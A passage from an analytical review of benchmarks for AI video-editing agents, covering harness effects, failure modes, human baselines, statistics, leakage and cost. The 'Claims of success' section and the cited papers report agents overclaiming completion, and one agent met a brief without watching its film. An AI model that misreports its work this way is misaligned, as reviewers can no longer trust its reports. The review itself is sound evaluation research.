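- **Time limits.** AgenticVBench stops an agent after 30 minutes or 200 turns, while Timeline-Bench allows 300 minutes. The Claude agents in Timeline-Bench typically took 51 to 61 minutes, so many of their runs would not have fitted into AgenticVBench's limit. With less time, an inefficient harness is a bigger disadvantage.
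- **Installed tools.** Timeline-Bench gives every coding agent a working transcription command. In AgenticVBench's sample runs, agents had to install speech recognition or text-to-speech programs themselves. Supplying the same tools to everyone probably reduces the differences between harnesses.
- **Newer models.** Timeline-Bench's matched pairs use models released after GPT-5.5. They may be better at making up for a harness's weaknesses, for example by writing their own tools.

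Large harness effects also occur outside video. On Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code than with the benchmark's own harness, although corrections to the grading explain part of the gain. Timeline-Bench compares widely used coding harnesses with one another, so smaller differences would be less surprising there.

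Adding tools designed for video can help even recent models. VIVID added 29 points to GPT-5.6-sol's Assembly score in Codex by extending the harness rather than replacing it. That gain is larger than the gap between Codex and OpenClaw in May.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that agents need native audio and video input to edit well. MMTB makes this plausible, but its tasks are short and most produce structured data. A direct test would run the same model on Timeline-Bench's briefs twice, once with stills and transcripts and once with the ability to watch and hear both the footage and its own render. None of the three benchmarks includes this comparison.

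## How far agents get and how long runs fail

In every harness researchers have tried, agents usually deliver a video, but it usually falls well short of a human editor's. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored highest of 20 agents on AgenticVBench in May 2026, averaging 31.0%, compared with 88.5% for human editors. The same model in OpenCode came second with 27.4%, but the leaderboard ameddserM shared gives margins of error of about four points for both, so their order is uncertain. By November, GPT-5.6-sol with VIVID's inspection tools had reached 58.6%.

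On Timeline-Bench in September 2026, the best of 16 agents, GPT-6 Astra in Codex with written editing advice, resolved 15 of the 56 tasks (26.8%). The average agent resolved 14.0%. The 26.8% isn't comparable to the 31.0% on AgenticVBench, because AgenticVBench gives partial credit while Timeline-Bench counts only edits that pass every test.

The table shows each of the ten models in Timeline-Bench with the harness in which it resolved the most tasks:

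| Model | Harness | Tasks resolved | Win-or-tie rate | Median minutes per run | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex, with advice | 15 | 24.4% | 21.4 | $9.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 13 | 23.2% | 58.5 | $20.90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenCode | 10 | 22.9% | 60.6 | $16.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 10 | 17.6% | 27.1 | $5.96 |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenCode | 7 | 17.0% | 25.9 | $3.46 |
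| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenCode | 6 | 13.1% | 25.1 | $6.96 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | OpenCode | 6 | 9.5% | 49.4 | $0.23 |
| DeepSeek Flash | OpenCode | 4 | 13.0% | 33.5 | $0.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 2 | 4.0% | 48.1 | $2.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 1 | 9.0% | 15.9 | $3.45 |

Spending more time or money does not reliably produce a good edit. Qwen 3.8 Max typically worked for more than twice as long as GPT-6 Astra but resolved only two tasks. Including failures, the cost per resolved task was about $2 for GLM 5.3 Flash and $36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GLM 5.3 Flash resolved fewer than half as many tasks.

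### Tasks that no agent resolved

Agents tended to fail the same tasks. Of the 56 tasks, 35 were not resolved by any agent, so all 125 successes came from the other 21. If each agent's successes had been spread randomly across the tasks, only about five would have gone unresolved.

The quality test could explain part of this, since the same three model judges score every edit and may consistently mark agents down on certain tasks. But the human editors' votes also vary greatly by task. Gupta and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the votes. The model assigns each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and predicts the chance of a win or tie from the difference between them. Difficulty varied 2.6 times as much as ability. On 54 of the 56 tasks, even the best agent was more likely to lose than to win or tie.

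The collection a task belongs to accounts for half of the variation in difficulty. Agents won or tied 28.7% of judgments on Cinestudy's editing exercises, but only 6.8% on the short vertical videos in UGC. Within a collection, difficulty had no significant relation to the length of the footage, the number of files, the length of the finished video or any of the 16 editing skills. But each collection has only 11 to 15 tasks, so the analysis could have missed a weak or moderate relation.

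### Why AgenticVBench runs failed

Cao and colleagues read the logs of failed runs in two task families and sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Typical failure | Repurpose | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context information loss | The agent uses up its budget before assembling anything | 83% | 0% |
| Temporal reasoning | It edits the wrong stretch of video | 1% | 65% |
| Modality misalignment | It leaves a sound fault in place, or adds sound that doesn't suit the picture | 10% | 24% |
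| Hallucinated grounding | It uses the wrong scene or makes up a premise | 6% | 11% |
| Failures classified | | 153 | 237 |

The "long-context information loss" that Cao and colleagues describe is closer to an agent running out of budget than forgetting what it has seen. Agents transcribed the entire source video, or made one set of thumbnails after another, and never began assembling an edit. With only four processor cores, an agent could spend much of its half-hour transcribing one long film.

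The 83% is a share of 153 failures, but the 20 agents made 2,160 attempts at Repurpose tasks. If those 153 were all the failures, the 83% amounts to only about 6% of attempts, and agents lost most of their points on videos they finished. The paper doesn't define what counted as a failure, so the 153 may be only a sample of the failures.

In Repair, the most common failure was editing the wrong part of the clip, and the median error in the start time ranged from 15 seconds to more than 100. In a clip as long as the Formula 1 broadcast (235 seconds), a random guess would typically miss by about 70 seconds. Unless most of the clips are much longer, some of these agents located the fault no better than random guessing would.

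Yet even agents told where the fault was still scored far below human editors. Each column of the table adds up to 100%, so every failure seems to have only one recorded cause, but an agent that fails to find an echo may also be unable to remove it. The table may therefore understate problems that would only have appeared later in the run.

The category for mismatched sound and picture includes quite different mistakes. In Repair, some agents left a sound fault untouched, perhaps because they couldn't detect it or had no good way to fix it. In Repurpose, some added narration to silent films. Invented content was less common, with about nine cases in Repurpose and 26 in Repair.

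Cao and colleagues also describe three styles of working:

- GPT-5.5 was a "smart parallelizer". It put many frames into one image to view them together, and combined several edits in one piece of code.
- Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were "extreme detailists". They read many frames before planning anything, then checked the finished video and corrected their own errors.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL were "direct executors". They started work before they had looked at enough of the material, relied heavily on one tool and submitted without checking.

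The first two styles did equally well on Repurpose, where GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code both scored 30%. The thorough approach probably cost more, since Repurpose runs averaged $2.74 in Claude Code and $1.55 in Codex, although each average covers two models with different prices. The styles are only tendencies. For example, when Gemini 3.1 Pro put nine clips in perfect order, it even wrote a program to double-check one of them.

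### A top score for an agent that never watched the film

Gemini 3.1 Pro made its recap of *KNEAD* using only the command line and without looking at the film, an extreme case of direct execution. Its narration begins "This is Olive. She can bake circles around her husband". One of its clips starts exactly one minute into the film, and another starts exactly three minutes in.

The frames that the agent extracted but never opened would have been little help. One set had one frame per minute, about six in total. According to Cao and colleagues, the agent took the other set from the ten-minute mark onward, but the film lasts 6 minutes and 20 seconds, so that set must have been empty. After rendering the video, the agent changed its frame rate and checked its length and picture size, but these steps could not have shown whether the pictures matched the words.

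The run probably got its top score for several reasons, though Cao and colleagues don't publish its results on the individual yes-or-no questions. The brief included a summary of the film, so a narration based on it could cover the main events in the right order. The questions about sound include whether the voice is consistent, and a synthetic voice sounds the same throughout. The agent also skipped the inspection that used up other agents' budgets, so it had no trouble finishing.

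It was probably also a lucky run, since the same agent averaged no more than 25% in any task family. Cao and colleagues call *KNEAD* a "frontier-floor" task, which presumably means that even leading agents usually score very low on it. They say that agents repeatedly met the formal requirements in Repurpose without looking at the source, but they don't report how often this happened or how such runs usually scored.

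### Complete edits that look unfinished

In Timeline-Bench, only 33 of the 896 runs delivered no video. Another 176 delivered one that failed a test of its format, its content or the brief's requirements. The remaining 687 passed all of those tests, but only 125 of them also passed the quality test. The other 562 failed on quality alone and made up most of the 771 unresolved runs.

Such edits made up 61 to 90% of unresolved runs for 15 of the 16 agents. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed an earlier test in 35 of its 55 unresolved runs. Most of the edits that failed only on quality came fairly close, with the median 0.82 standard deviations short of the required score, or about one point on the judges' ten-point scale. The panel is unreliable on single edits, so editors would probably have accepted some of them.

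The human editors could also write a note explaining each choice. Gupta and colleagues had a model sort the 1,101 notes from judgments that favored the reference edit. These are some of the subjects that came up, with the share of notes that mention each:

| Subject | As a strength of the reference edit | As a problem in the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall polish | 46.9% | 13.8% |
| Text and graphics | 29.4% | 8.9% |
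| Shot selection | 29.3% | 10.0% |
| Transitions and effects | 26.6% | 6.7% |
| Story and structure | 25.1% | 6.9% |
| Sound design | 20.9% | 5.1% |
| Pacing | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| Repeated footage | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Audio defects | 1.6% | 7.2% |

Altogether, 95% of the notes praise something in the reference edit, while only 44% name a problem in the agent's. Gupta and colleagues conclude that agents produce clean assemblies that lack finish. The conclusion is reasonable, but the way the notes were sorted exaggerates the contrast. A note such as "better graphics" counts as a strength of the reference edit, although the editor may have meant that the agent's graphics were poor. The most common reason, polish, is also vague and could refer to color, sound, titles, timing or a general impression that the editor couldn't explain.

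Obvious faults become less common as agents improve. Defects that a content test could catch, such as repeated footage, appear in the notes on rejected edits for 10% of edits by the six highest-rated agents and 19% by the three weakest agents that write code.

Agents were relatively strong on story. Editors could tick the aspects that had influenced them, and they ticked story in 84% of judgments that favored the agent and 72% of those that went against it. One editor preferred an agent's version because it "gets into the heist story more directly". Graphics showed the opposite pattern, ticked in 35% of judgments for the agent and 55% of those against it. This fits the differences between collections, as agents did worst in UGC, where editors ticked graphics in 91% of judgments.

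Agents also cut less often than professionals. Their edits typically changed shots 72% as often as the reference edit, and their longest static shot lasted 1.5 times as long. Halving the cut rate relative to the reference was associated with a 6.6-point drop in the win-or-tie rate, but cutting more often than the reference was not associated with any drop.

However, slow cutting can account for only a small part of the gap. The average agent's win-or-tie rate was 16.5%, more than 30 points short of an even match with the professionals. A cutting rate of 0.72 is a little less than half of a halving on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about three of those points. Adding cuts might not gain even those three points, because agents that cut faster may also be better at choosing shots.

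### What agents check before they finish

The 15 agents that wrote code averaged about 133 actions per run. Roughly 72 of these (54%) inspected the source material, 23 (17%) checked the agent's own render and 12 (9%) built the edit. The rest were for reading instructions, planning and making repairs. Only about 6% of shell commands failed, so technical errors were not a major obstacle.

The 9% understates how much editing took place. Gupta and colleagues count a new render as a repair if it follows a check, and a single command can rebuild the whole timeline. The order of the work is more informative. Agents did 98% of their inspection before the first render, which came 72 to 90% of the way through the run, so they had done nearly all their viewing before they saw any of their chosen shots in a finished sequence. Human editors go back to the footage throughout the job, often because they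 notice something missing when they watch a cut.

Lack of time doesn't explain this, because even the slowest agents typically used only about a fifth of the time allowed.

Fourteen of the 15 agents checked their output in 86 to 100% of runs. But only 5.5% of the problems that agents reported fixing after a check concerned pacing, story or choice of shots, while those subjects appear in 66% of the human editors' notes. The difference is very large, though the comparison is a little unfair to the agents. The editors had a second version to compare, while the agents had only their own, and agents may also have changed some shots without mentioning it.

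Agents also check their work routinely when programming. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. After producing a complete solution, the agents tried to verify it 99.5% of the time. When a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it in only 49% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 24% to 76%. In video editing, most checks don't seem to test for the faults that matter to editors.

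One reason may be that a weak edit breaks no rule that an agent can look up. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) measured how often evaluators reported progress that had not occurred. A separate model judge did this at a rate of 0.44 on a task where the measure of success was hidden, and at a rate of 0 on a task where anyone could check the work against a written specification. When the agent judged its own work on these tasks, the rates were 0.56 and 0.50, which suggests that a precise specification would not be enough if agents don't consult it. The experiment compared only two tasks with three repetitions each, but the parallel with editing is close, since a brief states a video's length but not the standard by which viewers judge its pacing.

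### Claims of success

In Timeline-Bench, agents claimed full success in 95.5% of the runs whose edit failed a test, so reviewers can't rely on the agents' closing messages to decide which edits need another look.

Many of these claims are not false in the ordinary sense. Agents never see the reference edit or the quality test, and 562 of the failed edits passed every test except that one. An agent that says such a video meets the brief may well be right.

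Agents claimed full success on at least 143 of the 176 videos that failed a more basic test, despite problems such as repeated footage or a missing line of speech. That is the minimum because only about 33 failed edits of any kind came without such a claim. A missing line was the most common way to fail a requirement of the brief, and an agent could have caught many such omissions by transcribing its own render.

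The same problem is common in programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified inaccurate claims and found that 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". In 56 other claims, the agent had completed a step or a limited check and inferred that the whole thing worked. A video agent makes a similar inference if it confirms that a file plays and has the right length, then calls the edit finished.

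According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in the reports it publishes with its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work. The paper also cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. That figure can't be compared directly with the 95.5%, which is a share of failed edits rather than of misaligned episodes.

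### Do better working habits produce better edits?

Among the agents that write code, those that checked their work more also resolved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.73. Checking may not be the cause, though, because a stronger model may both check more and edit better.

To separate the two, Gupta and colleagues also compared runs by the same agent, adjusting for task difficulty. They tested whether 17 features of how the agent worked predicted two outcomes, the human win-or-tie rate and whether the agent resolved the task. One or two of these 34 tests would likely look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, no feature predicted either outcome among runs by the same agent.

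The most promising habit was checking a render and then making a new one. Among different agents doing the same task, a one-standard-deviation increase in this habit was associated with a 2.1-point higher win-or-tie rate, which was significant after correction. Within the same agent, the difference was 1.5 points and not significant. Revising may still help, since each agent attempted each task only once and three noisy votes per edit could easily hide a small benefit. Results from checks for technical faults alone also can't show how much a good review of the pacing would help.

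Changing what an agent can do gives better evidence about causes than comparing its logs. Yu and colleagues had three video editing experts judge the process in one random run per task from Codex and one from Codex with VIVID. With VIVID, the share of runs that met the experts' criteria rose by 24.4 percentage points for choosing content and by 26.0 points for finding the right moments and cut points. These criteria cover problems similar to two of the failures that Cao and colleagues found in May, using the wrong scene and editing the wrong stretch.

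The experts could probably tell from the logs which runs had used VIVID, which may have influenced their ratings. But VIVID also raised AgenticVBench scores, and in three of the four families the scoring formulas don't depend on anyone's opinion. Agents can also use VIVID to transcribe speech and check their own renders, so the gain can't be credited to better viewing of the footage alone.

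## What the scores do and do not show

In most comparisons, agents still score well below human editors. It is tempting to conclude that agents can't yet do an editor's job. Even if the judging is sound, that conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The agents had a fair chance, with enough time and suitable equipment.
2. The comparison with people is like for like.
3. The benchmarks have enough tasks and runs to support their numbers.
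4. Agents earned their scores by editing, not through shortcuts or leaked answers.
5. The tasks represent what clients pay editors to do.

A false assumption about the test can bias the conclusion in either direction. Agents look worse than they are if they had too little time, and better if the answers leaked.

### Did agents run out of time?

| Benchmark | Limit per task | Time agents used | Attempts per task | Human comparison |
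|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMTB | 10 minutes | Averages of 3 to 9 minutes | 1 | None |
| AgenticVBench | 30 minutes, 200 turns | 8 to 23 minutes in three published logs | 3 | Film students, on some of the tasks |
| Timeline-Bench | 300 minutes | Medians of 16 to 61 minutes | 1 | One professional edit per task |
| FrontierVideo | 6 hours | Not given | 1 | None |

Timeline-Bench's five-hour time limit explains almost none of the agents' failures. Agents ran on a machine with 32 processor cores, and even the slowest typically stopped after about an hour. Across agents, median run time was almost uncorrelated with resolution rate (a correlation of 0.15). Gupta and colleagues also ran every model at its highest reasoning setting.

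The prompt told agents to read the brief and complete it, without asking them to use the time available. More time wouldn't help an agent that stops after 20 minutes, although an instruction to keep revising might. Extra attempts would help only a little, since the 16 agents together made 16 attempts at each task and only 21 of the 56 tasks had an edit that passed.

AgenticVBench restricted agents much more tightly. They had half an hour on a four-core machine for work that takes people between half an hour and a week, and the models ran at their default settings. The agent that put nine clips in perfect order took 22.6 minutes, although the clips totaled less than 18 seconds. The average Sequencing task has about 14 clips, so an equally careful agent could easily run out of time.

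In Repurpose, agents used up their budget before assembling anything in about 6% of attempts. If those runs had all matched the human score of 0.95, the average across all agents would have risen by less than six points, while the best agent was 65 points behind the humans. This rough upper bound on the effect of running out of budget assumes that Cao and colleagues classified every such failure, and it leaves out agents that finished in time but hurried.

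The time limit matters most in MMTB. Codex used an average of 529 of the 600 seconds, and 39% of its failures were timeouts. It solved 17 of the 105 tasks, and would have solved about 51 if every run that timed out had succeeded. The true effect of the limit is surely smaller, but its size is unknown because Heo and colleagues never varied the limit. They expect that more time might fix runs in which an agent checked too much or got stuck installing tools, but they don't expect it to fix runs in which the agent relied on the wrong evidence or lost information while converting the media.

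Across 11 combinations of model and harness, agents solved 28.7% of tasks in the quarter of the benchmark with the shortest audio and video (42 seconds or less), but only 11.6% in the quarter with the longest (3.5 to 49 minutes). Long recordings may be harder to understand, or they may leave agents less time to finish the rest of the job within the time limit.

FrontierVideo's six-hour limit included rendering on machines without graphics processors, which left less time for editing. An object missing from the finished project could mean that the agent overlooked it or ran out of time. The experiment wasn't designed to separate the effect of the time limit from other causes.

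### Were the people doing the same job?

*Can AI agents do real-world post-production work?* (2026), the AgenticVBench paper, describes its human reference as "human experts", a generous label for undergraduate and graduate students in film production programs. The students worked from the same footage and requirements as the agents, with the instructions reformatted as a PDF, and Cao and colleagues scored their work by the same rules. They did a sample of tasks chosen to match the benchmark in difficulty and type of media, but the paper doesn't give the sample's size or the time the students took.

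One difference in the scoring favors the humans. Their score is the median of three students' results, while an agent's is the average of three attempts, which counts every failure.

The effect is largest when each attempt either succeeds completely or gets zero. If people succeed 79% of the time, at least two of three attempts will succeed on about 89% of tasks, so the human score will be about 89%. An agent that succeeds 31% of the time scores 31%, but under the rule for humans it would score only 23%. If all of AgenticVBench's tasks were like this, using averages for both sides would shrink the reported gap of 57 points to about 48. Most of its tasks give partial credit, so the distortion is probably smaller, and it can't explain most of the gap in either case.

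The students also used ordinary editing software and could watch and hear the footage, while the agents worked through a harness. That difference is fair if a client is choosing between a person and an agent, because each should be tested with its normal tools. But the comparison can't show how well a model understands film, because it doesn't separate the model from its tools.

Heo and colleagues left out a human baseline because editors rarely work by typing commands. Forcing them to would produce an artificially low score, and letting them use Premiere Pro would mean comparing two different ways of working. As a result, we don't know whether the 60 tasks that both of their main agents failed are hard for people too.

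Timeline-Bench compares agents with finished professional edits, which is a demanding standard. For the 15 Cinestudy tasks, an editor picked the reference from public submissions partly for its quality. Agents still did better on Cinestudy than on any other collection, so this selection can't be the main reason they lose to the reference edits.

Timeline-Bench has no human score to compare with the agents' scores, because Gupta and colleagues didn't give a brief to a second professional and enter the result in the same blind comparison. A competent editor might win or tie against a carefully chosen reference much less than half the time. An agent's 24% would be much closer to human performance if editors scored 35% than if they scored 55%.

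The resolution rate couldn't provide this figure either. The quality test requires a lead over the reference, so an exact copy of the reference would normally fail. A human edit would need the same lead as an agent's, even if the judges didn't overrate the human edit, so 100% is not a realistic human score.

### How much 56 tasks can show

The best resolution rate on Timeline-Bench is 26.8%, with a 95% interval of 15.8% to 40.3%. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code resolved 13 tasks, with an interval of 13.0% to 36.4%. These intervals overlap so much that the order at the top is close to arbitrary, and a small change in the quality test's margins can swap the two agents' places.

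Cutting the uncertainty from 11 points to 5 would take roughly 250 to 300 tasks. The intervals also leave out variation between attempts, because each agent tried each task only once. MMTB has the same weakness, with one attempt at each of 105 tasks. Its best result, 37.1%, is uncertain by about nine points either way.

The interval for all agents together looks much tighter. Gupta and colleagues give an average resolution rate of 14.0%, with an interval of 11.7% to 16.4%, but that interval treats the 896 runs as independent. They aren't, because the agents attempted the same 56 tasks and tended to fail the same ones. If we treat the tasks as a sample of similar work, the uncertainty is at least five points either way, about twice the published margin.

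How much tasks differ from one another also affects what a score means. The Rasch model that Gupta and colleagues fitted to the editors' votes has this form, where p is the chance of a win or tie:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + agent's ability − task's difficulty

On this scale, the standard deviation is 0.51 for the agents' abilities and 0.83 for the tasks' difficulties. The finding that difficulty varies 2.6 times as much as ability compares variances, which are the squares of these numbers. The ratio of the standard deviations is only 1.6.

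If an agent has a 20% chance of a win or tie on an average task, replacing it with an agent one standard deviation stronger raises the chance to 29%, while giving the same agent a task one standard deviation easier raises it to 36%. The choice of tasks can therefore affect a benchmark's scores more than the choice of agent does. Agents' average win-or-tie rate on Timeline-Bench was 16.5%, but it would have been about 29% with only Cinestudy tasks and 7% with only UGC tasks, so none of these figures should be read as AI's success rate at editing in general.

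Rankings depend less on the mix of tasks than scores do, because every agent faces the same tasks. After removing the effect of task difficulty, Gupta and colleagues found no sign that particular agents were better at particular editing skills. An agent that did well on these tasks should therefore do fairly well on others, although 56 tasks may be too few to reveal a moderate specialty. The ranking also hardly changed when they left out any one of the 43 editors.

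These numbers are good enough to separate the strongest agents from the weakest and to show that all of them were far behind the reference edits, but not to identify the best agent.

### Shortcuts and leaked answers

Shortcuts and leaks raise scores, so they can't explain why scores are low. They matter more for judging whether agents are improving.

AgenticVBench takes all its source videos from public channels, and its published logs show agents downloading programs from the internet. An agent making a recap of *KNEAD* needed the film's title for the title card, so it could have searched for information about the film. A model may also have learned the plot of a well-known film such as *Mulholland Drive* in training. Cao and colleagues kept source details out of the instructions where they could and submitted dishonest work to test the scoring code. They don't report searching the logs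 for agents that looked up the originals.

AgenticVBench also publishes its complete scoring questions. This lets other researchers examine the benchmark, but it also lets anyone building an agent tune it to the questions. There is no evidence that such tuning caused the rise in the benchmark's best score between May and November, and the newer agents had better models and inspection tools. Still, scores on new, hidden tasks would be better evidence of how much agents had improved.

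Gupta and colleagues searched their logs and found no instance of an agent accessing a reference edit. The only web activity was 29 searches by the agent that controlled DaVinci Resolve through the screen. They also compared the digital fingerprints of the 56 reference edits with those of the 5,003 files given to agents and found no match. The fingerprint check detects only exact copies, because re-encoding a video changes its fingerprint, but together the two checks make a leak unlikely.

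*FrontierVideo* has the strongest protection against leakage. It keeps 80 of its 100 tasks private, and its agents have no internet access except the connection to their own model. That connection is a small weakness because every test sends the private inputs to the company that runs the model. Some reference videos also come from public projects, and *FrontierVideo* acknowledges that a model may have seen their code in training. If future agents improve much faster on the 20 public tasks than on the private ones, leakage would be a likely reason.

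Controls also have to catch scoring that rejects good work. FrontierVideo tests its scoring with valid alternatives, such as the same shape built with different geometry, to confirm that an unusual method doesn't lose points.

### What the tasks leave out of an editor's job

The scores are based on short videos. Timeline-Bench's reference edits have a median length of 60 seconds, and no brief allows more than five and a quarter minutes. AgenticVBench's open briefs are also for short videos, such as trailers and social clips. None of these scores measures whether an agent can sustain a story for an hour or more, as an editor of documentaries or television has to.

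Language coverage is narrow too. Speech in MMTB is mostly English, some of the documents include German and French, and Heo and colleagues don't systematically cover right-to-left languages or non-Latin scripts. These scripts matter because editing often involves captions and titles. Cao and colleagues also list languages, regions and genres among the areas where their benchmark should expand.

The largest omission is collaboration with other people. In AgenticVBench, Timeline-Bench and FrontierVideo, an agent gets one brief and submits its work once. It can't ask a client questions or revise a first version after a director asks for a slower opening. Editors normally also exchange work with colleagues in sound, color and graphics.

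Adding clients would not necessarily widen the gap between agents and human editors. Agents rarely fix pacing or story problems on their own, but a client would point them out. Agents might therefore gain more from a round of notes than human editors do, if they can make the changes without spoiling something else.

Coding agents wrote the projects for some of FrontierVideo's reference videos while human experts watched successive renders and guided the revisions. Agents even designed and built some of those for Motion Fusion, the category in which every agent scored lowest when copying the reference videos. With expert guidance, agents can produce videos good enough to serve as references. Comparing this work with the agents' scores is not a fair test of revision, because copying exact movements from someone else's video is a different job from developing one's own design. The paper also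 doesn't report how many rounds of notes the experts gave or how many hours they spent.

Because the benchmarks leave out parts of the job, it is not safe to treat a high score as proof that an agent could replace an editor, or a low score as proof that it would be useless to one. An editor might save hours by starting from an agent's rough cut, even if it would lose a blind comparison with a finished edit. Cao and colleagues recommend that people continue to supervise such agents, but none of these four benchmarks measures how much time a supervised agent saves.

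### What testing an agent costs

Cost is probably one reason most agents get only one attempt. At the average costs Gupta and colleagues report, running all 16 agents through Timeline-Bench once cost about $10,700 in model fees. Three passes would cost about $32,000, not including pay for people to watch the extra videos. AgenticVBench's runs were cheaper, at a little over a dollar each, and the full set with three attempts per task cost about $7,477.

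Costs vary widely even for the same model and the same result. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved ten Timeline-Bench tasks in both OpenCode and Claude Code, but a run cost an average of $16.96 in OpenCode and $41.27 in Claude Code. Across the 12 agents for which the harness recorded costs, more expensive agents tended to resolve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This is probably more because stronger models have higher prices than because spending more on a given model helps.

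The fees also leave out the cost of checking the work. DeepSeek Flash's edits cost only 13 cents on average, but agents' own claims of success are unreliable, so someone still has to watch each edit and usually reject it.

### Who built the benchmarks, and which models they tested

Some of the builders have an interest in the results. MMTB's builders include people from Krafton AI, which helped develop one of the harnesses they tested. The team added tools for hearing and watching media to that harness, and this version got the best score. Turning those tools on and off was a reasonable way to test their effect, and the code is public, but outside teams may not have tuned rival harnesses as carefully.

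Gupta and colleagues work at TensorTest, part of Ritivel Labs, and Cao and colleagues work at Philo Labs. Neither team entered an editing agent of its own in its original ranking, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. By contrast, Creatify's *VideoAdAgent Bench v1* ranks the company's own two advertising agents first and second. Creatify graded the videos with the rubric its staff use for their own advertisements and reports that its better agent beat competing agents in 85% of comparisons. The result could be correct, but a rubric based on one company's idea of a good advertisement favors products built to the same idea.

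The models tested also limit what the scores show about current agents. Timeline-Bench's September study used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge but did not test it, since Anthropic released it only that month. GPT-6.1 Sol came second on FrontierVideo in November but wasn't in the September study. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the only model in both rankings, so readers can't estimate a model's missing result on one from its result on the other.

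MMTB's scores are probably the most outdated. Gemini 3.1 Pro led MMTB in May, but in September it resolved fewer Timeline-Bench tasks than any other model. Although the two benchmarks test different work and used different harnesses, MMTB's leader was clearly no longer a good guide to what the best agents could do.
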